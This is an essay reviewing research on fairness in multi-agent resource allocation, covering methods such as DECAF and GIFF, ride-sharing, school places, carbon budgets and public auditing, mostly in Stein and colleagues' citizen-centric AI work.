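None of these systems remembers whom it has disappointed before. Two methods from 2025, by Ashwin Kumar and William Yeoh of Washington University in St Louis, use running totals of what each agent or group has received. In both, each agent's software scores its possible actions, and a central allocator chooses the combination with the highest total score that the available resources allow. The operator sets a weight β between 0 and 1:

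score = (1 − β) × utility + β × fairness

In *DECAF*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) train software by trial and error to predict an action's long-term effects. The main fairness reward is a fall in the variance of the agents' accumulated utilities, meaning how widely those utilities are spread around their average. One version learns a single combined score, so the operator has to retrain it to change β. Another learns utility and fairness separately, so the operator can change β while the system is running. A third adds a fairness estimate to an existing utility model.

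In one test, four agents compete for a single job over 100 steps, and nobody earns anything during a handover. If one agent keeps the job throughout, it earns 100 and the other three earn nothing. Constant handovers reduce the total to 50. The best equal plan gives each agent one long turn, so each earns 24 and the total is 96. With β at 0.2, the version with separate estimates reached a total of 95.8, and its worst-off agent earned 22.2.

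Fairness reduced the total much more in a test where ten agents compete for resources that make them faster and larger, so that early winners keep winning. One DECAF setting produced a total of 140, with 3.6 for the worst-off agent, while another produced a total of 108, with 8.9 for the worst-off agent. The tests use small artificial worlds, and none of the main ones involves ride-sharing.

The second method, GIFF, needs no further training. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, start from an existing estimate, Q, of an action's long-term value. They add Q to the agent's running total and calculate how much this would change the chosen measure of fairness.

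Suppose driver A has had two trips and driver B six, and a new trip is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, who is closer. The variance of their totals is now 4. It would fall to 2.25 if A took the trip and rise to 9 if B did, so the fairness terms are +1.75 for A and −5 for B. A's score is (1 − β) + 1.75β and B's is 2(1 − β) − 5β. The trip goes to B if β is below about 0.13 and to A if it is higher. Because the utility and fairness terms use different scales, a β of 0.5 would be far from an even balance between them.

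A second weight, δ, controls a correction that compares an agent's fairness gain with the average gain if others took the resource. Without this correction, some fairness measures would never lead an agent to give up the job in the four-agent test, because they improve whenever anybody earns more. Kumar and Yeoh prove that raising β never lowers GIFF's estimate of the fairness gain in a single round. For several measures, though not the Gini index, they also prove that the estimate is never higher than the real gain. The second proof assumes that the values of Q are exact, but learned values are approximate.

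Kumar and Yeoh tested GIFF on real requests from Manhattan between 8 am and noon, with 1,000 simulated vehicles. They measured how much the share of passengers' requests served varied between pairs of origin and destination neighbourhoods, and how much the number of trips varied between drivers. GIFF balanced fairness and service better than Simple Incentives, an earlier method built for ride-sharing. At high fairness weights, one variant of the earlier method made drivers' trip numbers less equal than they were with no adjustment, while GIFF kept making them more equal. Kumar and Yeoh plot these results as curves and give no percentage gains. In a separate test on homelessness services, GIFF cut the Gini index between groups by 60 per cent for nine in ten of the 38 ways they grouped households.

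The 2024 ride-sharing study, which Stein's fellowship helped fund, partly meets the fellowship's aims of long-term fairness and openness to the people affected. It handles a stream of requests and shows riders their options, but each simulated rider travels only once, so it can't test whether the same people keep losing out.

DECAF and GIFF come closer to the long-term part of the aim, at least in simulation. But GIFF's passenger measure covers groups, so it would miss one unlucky commuter in a well-served neighbourhood. With DECAF, an operator can see how much fairness counted in a decision, but Kumar and Yeoh do not test whether passengers could understand or challenge it. Both methods also rely on every agent to report honest scores, so they lack the protection against misreporting that Stein and his colleagues try to provide.

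## Why Stein holds that trustworthy systems must be fair

Stein's case for fairness is partly practical. In *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, Stein and Yazdanpanah argue that software for sharing resources could make transport cleaner or get help to people after a disaster, among other benefits, but only if the public can trust it. A ride-sharing service with few users has few journeys to combine, and a charging planner can't plan around drivers who won't say when they need to leave. On this view, trust requires fair decisions, among other things, so an unfair system may lose much of the efficiency its designers wanted.

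Stein and Yazdanpanah name four properties a system needs for people to trust it. The examples in the table apply them to a shared-ride service.

| Property | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen-aware | Learns people's needs and preferences while respecting their privacy | It knows that a rider needs a wheelchair space |
| Citizen-beneficial | Acts for people's benefit and encourages socially useful behaviour | It offers a discount for travelling outside the rush hour |
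| Citizen-sensitive | Makes fair, inclusive and equitable decisions | It doesn't leave the same district waiting every day |
| Citizen-auditable | Explains its decisions and lets people respond to them | A rider can find out why she waited, and object |

Fairness belongs mainly to the citizen-sensitive property, but it depends on the other three. A service can't allow for a rider's wheelchair if it has no information about it, and riders can't tell whether the software shares out seats fairly if they can't see how it does so.

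Fairness can also conflict with privacy. Stein and Yazdanpanah want each person to have a software agent that keeps her data and shares only what the service needs for each transaction. This protects her privacy, but without data on which riders are disabled, a service can't easily check whether disabled riders wait longer. Stein and Yazdanpanah also propose independent bodies that would pool anonymised data to help new agents learn preferences. These bodies could perhaps run such checks too.

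### Why each domain needs its own measure

Stein and Yazdanpanah want each domain to have its own measure of fairness because perceptions of fairness vary. They would have lawyers and social scientists help define each measure, but their reasoning makes sense only if the public helps define it too.

In their pricing example, people might want fixed prices in health care but accept varying transport fares. One possible reason is that a patient usually can't postpone treatment until the price falls, whereas many riders can travel later. A measure such as the Gini index would not capture this difference, because it contains no information about what a price may legitimately depend on.

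Stein and Yazdanpanah offer the contrast as a possibility and cite no survey for it. Koohy, Buermann and colleagues, including Stein, give it some support in *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI* (2024). They note that customers accept changing prices in hospitality, where demand can far exceed supply, but that Amazon's attempt to charge different prices backfired. They also warn that a badly designed pricing rule can raise ride-sharing fares during a natural disaster. A rider who accepts a higher fare on a busy Friday night may well object to one during a flood, so even a separate measure for each domain could be too coarse.

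### Incentives that treat people differently

Koohy and colleagues are interested in adaptive incentives, which are rewards or prices that software adjusts as conditions change and people respond. They want everyone to have fair access to these incentives, but also want the incentives to suit people's different needs.

Suppose a service wants two riders to travel after the rush hour. One would do so for £1. The other, a parent who would have to pay for more childcare, would need £5. Offering each £2 treats them equally, but only the first rider can afford to accept. Tailoring the offers would include the parent, but it would pay her five times as much for the same change and give other riders a reason to invent childcare costs. Koohy and colleagues call for tools to balance such aims but do not propose a rule for doing so.

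They also warn that richer neighbourhoods may demand, and be able to afford, better transport. Software that sends vehicles wherever people will pay most can favour these neighbourhoods without anyone intending it, just as the payment rule for charging slots passed over the care worker.

Charging passengers different fares for a shared ride makes the system harder to trust. Under the ride-sharing mechanism that Stein helped design, one passenger can pay for a whole journey because she requested a ride a moment before the other. There is a reason for the rule, but a passenger who knows only the two fares can't tell it from favouritism.

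Koohy and colleagues question the practical value of strategyproofness, a property Stein aims for in much of his other work. A strategyproof system guarantees that people do best by reporting their wishes honestly, but they may still misreport them if they don't understand this.

### Do people care about envy?

Koohy and colleagues have similar doubts about envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. They think it is too abstract to match what people care about, and cite an experiment from Herreiner and Puppe's *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (2007). The experiment involved 204 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. Groups of two or three bargained by computer over virtual objects, which were worth different amounts of money to different people. If a group failed to agree in time, its members earned nothing for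 that round.

One of Herreiner and Puppe's examples has three objects and 5 units of money to share. Each person values the objects differently.

| | Object A | Object B | Object C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets A, person 2 gets B and the money, and person 3 gets C, everyone's payoff is 45. But person 3 envies person 1, because A would be worth 50 to her. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy but makes the payoffs unequal, at 45, 40 and 50.

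About 70 per cent of the participants' choices had the smallest possible gap in payoffs, while 51 per cent were envy-free in the two-person games and 31 per cent in the three-person games. In one set of two-person problems, the most equal division left somebody envious, yet 62 of the 70 pairs that reached agreement chose it and only four chose the envy-free alternative. When the most equal division was also envy-free, 66 of 70 pairs chose it. The difference is small but statistically significant, and Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness matters as a secondary consideration.

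This supports the doubt about envy-freeness and gives some support to measures such as the Gini index, which compare one person's result with another's. It does not show that abstractness is the reason. Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge that envy may have mattered less because the objects were only a step towards a cash payment. The participants could also see one another's payoffs on the screen. A bus passenger can't see how much another rider's trip is worth to him, but she can see that he leaves at eight and she leaves at nine, so envy may be the easier comparison for her.

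### An equal budget that people thought unfair

Stein also helped to ask members of the public about a specific rule, a "citizen carbon budget" that would give everyone in the UK a monthly limit on the emissions from their food, travel and home energy. For this study, *Like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic*, Reyes-Cruz, Craigon and colleagues (2024) built an app to provoke discussion of the idea without advocating it. The app contained no AI, so the study offers evidence about how people judge an allocation rule but little about how they judge an autonomous system.

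The researchers held a three-hour workshop with four people from three organisations, representing industry, a charity and policymaking. They then asked 12 members of the public, aged 24 to 68, to use the app for a month in the summer of 2023, and interviewed them before and after. One person missed the second interview. Each user had the same monthly budget of 1,083 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on average UK emissions, and entered meals, journeys and meter readings by hand.

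The budgets were equal, with a Gini index of 0, and people in both groups objected to that equality. A single parent could not afford a more economical car. Another participant started work early and finished late, when there was no public transport, while a third could walk everywhere they needed to go. Some people use more energy because of a serious illness. Even a budget for each household would be hard to set, because one participant's son lived with them only part of the time.

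Other objections concerned who should bear the burden. The charity's representative compared the scheme to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, because it shifted responsibility to individuals who could change little. Some participants pointed to companies and to celebrities with private jets. Several disliked the idea of government monitoring, and some feared penalties or a loss of freedom.

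The workshop participants preferred to ask each person to improve on their own past record, for example by halving their emissions. That approach has its own fairness problem, because someone who emits 1,000 kg a month could keep emitting 500, while someone who has already cut down to 300 would have to reach 150.

With so few participants, the study can show which objections people raise but not how common they are. Most users spent less than half their budget, partly because some couldn't enter their energy use, so they were mainly judging an imagined, stricter scheme. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues also did not compare the equal budget with one adjusted for need, so it is unclear whether a fairer rule would have won more trust. Eleven of the 12 kept using the app for the full four weeks despite the objections, but they could earn £100 for doing so.

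### Trust without fairness, and fairness without trust

People may trust an unfair system because they can't see the unfairness. A ride-hailing passenger, for example, sees only her own wait. A case from Amsterdam, where the city allocates secondary school places, involves trust in a promise. It appears in Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026*, which Stein co-edited.

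Mayesha Tasnim, Joseph Trevorrow and Nirav Ajmeri model the Amsterdam system as a random order in which each student takes the best remaining school on her list. A student who lists enough schools but gets none of them is guaranteed a place at one, and the city creates about 4 per cent more places to meet that guarantee. Officials tell families that it is safe to list schools honestly, but a student who wants only three schools can fill the rest of her list with schools that are almost impossible to get into. If she misses the three she wants, she will probably get nothing in the main round, and the guarantee then gives her another chance at them.

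Tasnim and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this tactic never does worse than honesty and can do better. In their simulation of 100 students and 20 schools, the guarantee failed once more than 60 per cent of students used the tactic, because there were too few extra places. Families who trust the official advice may therefore lose out to those who don't.

People can also distrust a fair system. Koohy and colleagues note that people's difficulty in understanding randomness limits the use of even fair random procedures. Similarly, a rider who gets the bad slot today may distrust a rotation that will treat her well tomorrow.

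These cases are less damaging if the claim is about which systems deserve trust. The University of Southampton describes the aim of Stein's fellowship project as building "trusted (and trustworthy)" systems. People trust a system when they are willing to rely on it, and it is trustworthy when they would be right to. An unfair system can therefore be trusted without being trustworthy. But the practical argument depends on actual trust, because that is what brings people to the service. Fairness can produce that trust only if people can recognise fair treatment, so much of the argument depends on explanation and auditing.

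People may also use a service they do not trust. In Wilson, North Carolina, an on-demand minibus service is the only public transport. In a survey reported in the 2026 proceedings, 86 per cent of respondents had no car and 57 per cent had annual incomes below $25,000. Many of them would have to keep using the service even if it were unfair, so the practical reason for treating them fairly is weak, although the moral reason is especially strong. Stein and Yazdanpanah do not rely on the practical reason alone, since they also want systems to reflect society's ethical values and minimise discrimination.

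Unfairness may be harder to measure when people can leave. Mirthe Dankloff, Yining Yuan, Ajmeri and Yazdanpanah simulated a bank that decides on loans over five rounds. Each applicant can see what happens to ten others, eight of them from her own group. A rejected applicant who could have repaid leaves if the bank also rejected her in the previous round. A rejected applicant also leaves if, among the people she can see, the bank has been rejecting her group more often than the other. Applicants also leave if the bank correctly rejects them as unable to repay.

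With no fairness rule, the disadvantaged group left faster, so the shares of the two groups still applying differed by 26.6 percentage points in the second round. The bank's measured unfairness was then lower than in a version where nobody could leave, because it had lost people it treated badly.

Dankloff and colleagues also tested three fairness rules. Their measure of long-term unfairness is 0 when decisions don't cause the groups' prospects to diverge.

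| Rule | Long-term unfairness in round 5 | Accuracy in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.244 | 73.4% |
| Equal approval rates for both groups | 0.610 | 68.5% |
| Equal approval rates among people able to repay | 0.329 | 69.0% |
| Group membership must not affect later approval | 0.053 | 68.3% |

Two common fairness rules produced more long-term unfairness than no rule. The rule that performed best was designed to control almost the same quantity that the test measures, so its low score is unsurprising. But it also kept the two groups' departure rates close, which it was not directly designed to do. The simulation can't show whether unfairness drives real people away, because the researchers built that response into it.

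### Who chooses the measure, and who checks it

If people disagree about fairness, somebody has to decide which measure the software will use. Stein and Yazdanpanah propose a continuing exchange between the system and the public. Explanations would cover the system's purpose as well as its technical workings, and people would use them to monitor its behaviour and, within legal limits, adjust it to their own ethical preferences.

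Personal settings work well for choices that affect only one person, such as how far she is willing to walk to a stop, but they can't settle a rule that everyone shares. In the three-rider example, rider 1 might choose the highest total utility and rider 3 the max-min aim, but the bus can follow only one timetable. In a higher-stakes example from Koohy and colleagues, one user wants a vehicle to put its occupants' safety first, and another wants it to also consider the safety of pedestrians, who have no settings to change.

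Koohy and colleagues suggest drawing on "liquid democracy", in which people can cast their own vote or pass it to someone they trust. But a vote on which measure of fairness to use needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule can change the winner, as it did for the bus stops. In their evidence to Parliament, Kiden and colleagues turn the four properties into principles for government AI, call for audits of past decisions, and propose that non-profit trusts represent communities while the systems are being developed. With representatives, passengers would not have to inspect the software themselves, although somebody would still have to choose the representatives.

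Experiments can partly answer whether ordinary people can audit such systems. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people without specialist training to assess AI systems that help governments make decisions, such as who gets public housing. Each person judged up to three of 13 scenarios, rating the risk of a mistake and naming the groups that the system might harm.

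Participants' risk ratings rose by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of severity in the researchers' ratings. While 81.5 per cent named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, participants found only about 52 per cent of the expected groups on average. They usually noticed risks related to race or national origin, but identified parents in only 29 per cent of the relevant cases and age groups in 43 per cent. Those gaps would matter in transport, where a parent with a pushchair or an elderly passenger may need more time to board.

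The study suggests that members of the public can contribute to an audit but shouldn't be its only safeguard. The conditions were also favourable, because Jackson and colleagues excluded people who failed a short quiz on AI bias and showed the rest a worked example by a fictional social worker, which may have steered them towards concerns about inequality. The researchers themselves chose which groups counted as "correct". They think taking part in audits may increase trust, but they did not test this.

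The answers also show that it may be hard to define fairness by asking people. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5 per cent agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider needs and well-being. The results of a public consultation could therefore vary greatly with the wording of the questions.

An auditor also needs an adequate explanation to work from. In the 2026 proceedings, Matteo Baldoni and colleagues imagine a passenger whose ride request fails. The service could truthfully tell her that no vehicle was available, but leave out that she needed an accessible vehicle, that one had broken down, and that a local policy had given the others to passengers with higher priority. The software that assigns vehicles may not have all of this information. Baldoni and colleagues propose that each part of the system be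 required to account for its decisions to the parts that depend on it, so that the service can assemble a full answer. The passenger could then challenge the priority policy instead of blaming the dispatcher. They have not tested the idea on real passengers.

### From simulations to real services

Stein was again among the editors of *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025* (Du, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025), who said they wanted to extend the field from designing systems to deploying and evaluating them in the real world. One of the papers, by Seoyeong Park and Munindar Singh, is about software that helps food banks share out limited supplies by asking households to accept substitutes for the food they prefer, so that more people get something suitable.

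Park and Singh tested with real people whether a persuasive message would lead them to accept more substitutes. Participants accepted 63.7 per cent of substitutes with a message and 62.5 per cent without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet nearly all those who answered a survey afterwards said they would probably accept a food they had refused if they knew that doing so would benefit society. What people say about cooperation may therefore be a poor guide to what they do, which is also a reason for caution about the carbon-budget interviews.

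Singh is also on the team working on the minibus service in Wilson. Their software estimates which riders might move a flexible trip, such as shopping, to another time, and asks them to do so without changing the fare. Early simulations, in which only four simulated riders made all the requests, are not encouraging. At 200 requests the software performed about as well as a simpler method. At 400 it served slightly fewer requests, 66 per cent against 68 per cent, and the average detour nearly doubled.

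The team plans a pilot in Wilson in spring 2027. Before that, it intends to show people requests that emphasise fairness, community benefit or efficiency, and to measure whether they agree, whether they think the request is fair and whether they trust the system. This would bring the work closer to testing the link between fairness and trust. But the software will ask for the same change of time whatever the wording, so the experiment can show whether talking about fairness wins trust, not whether deciding fairly does.
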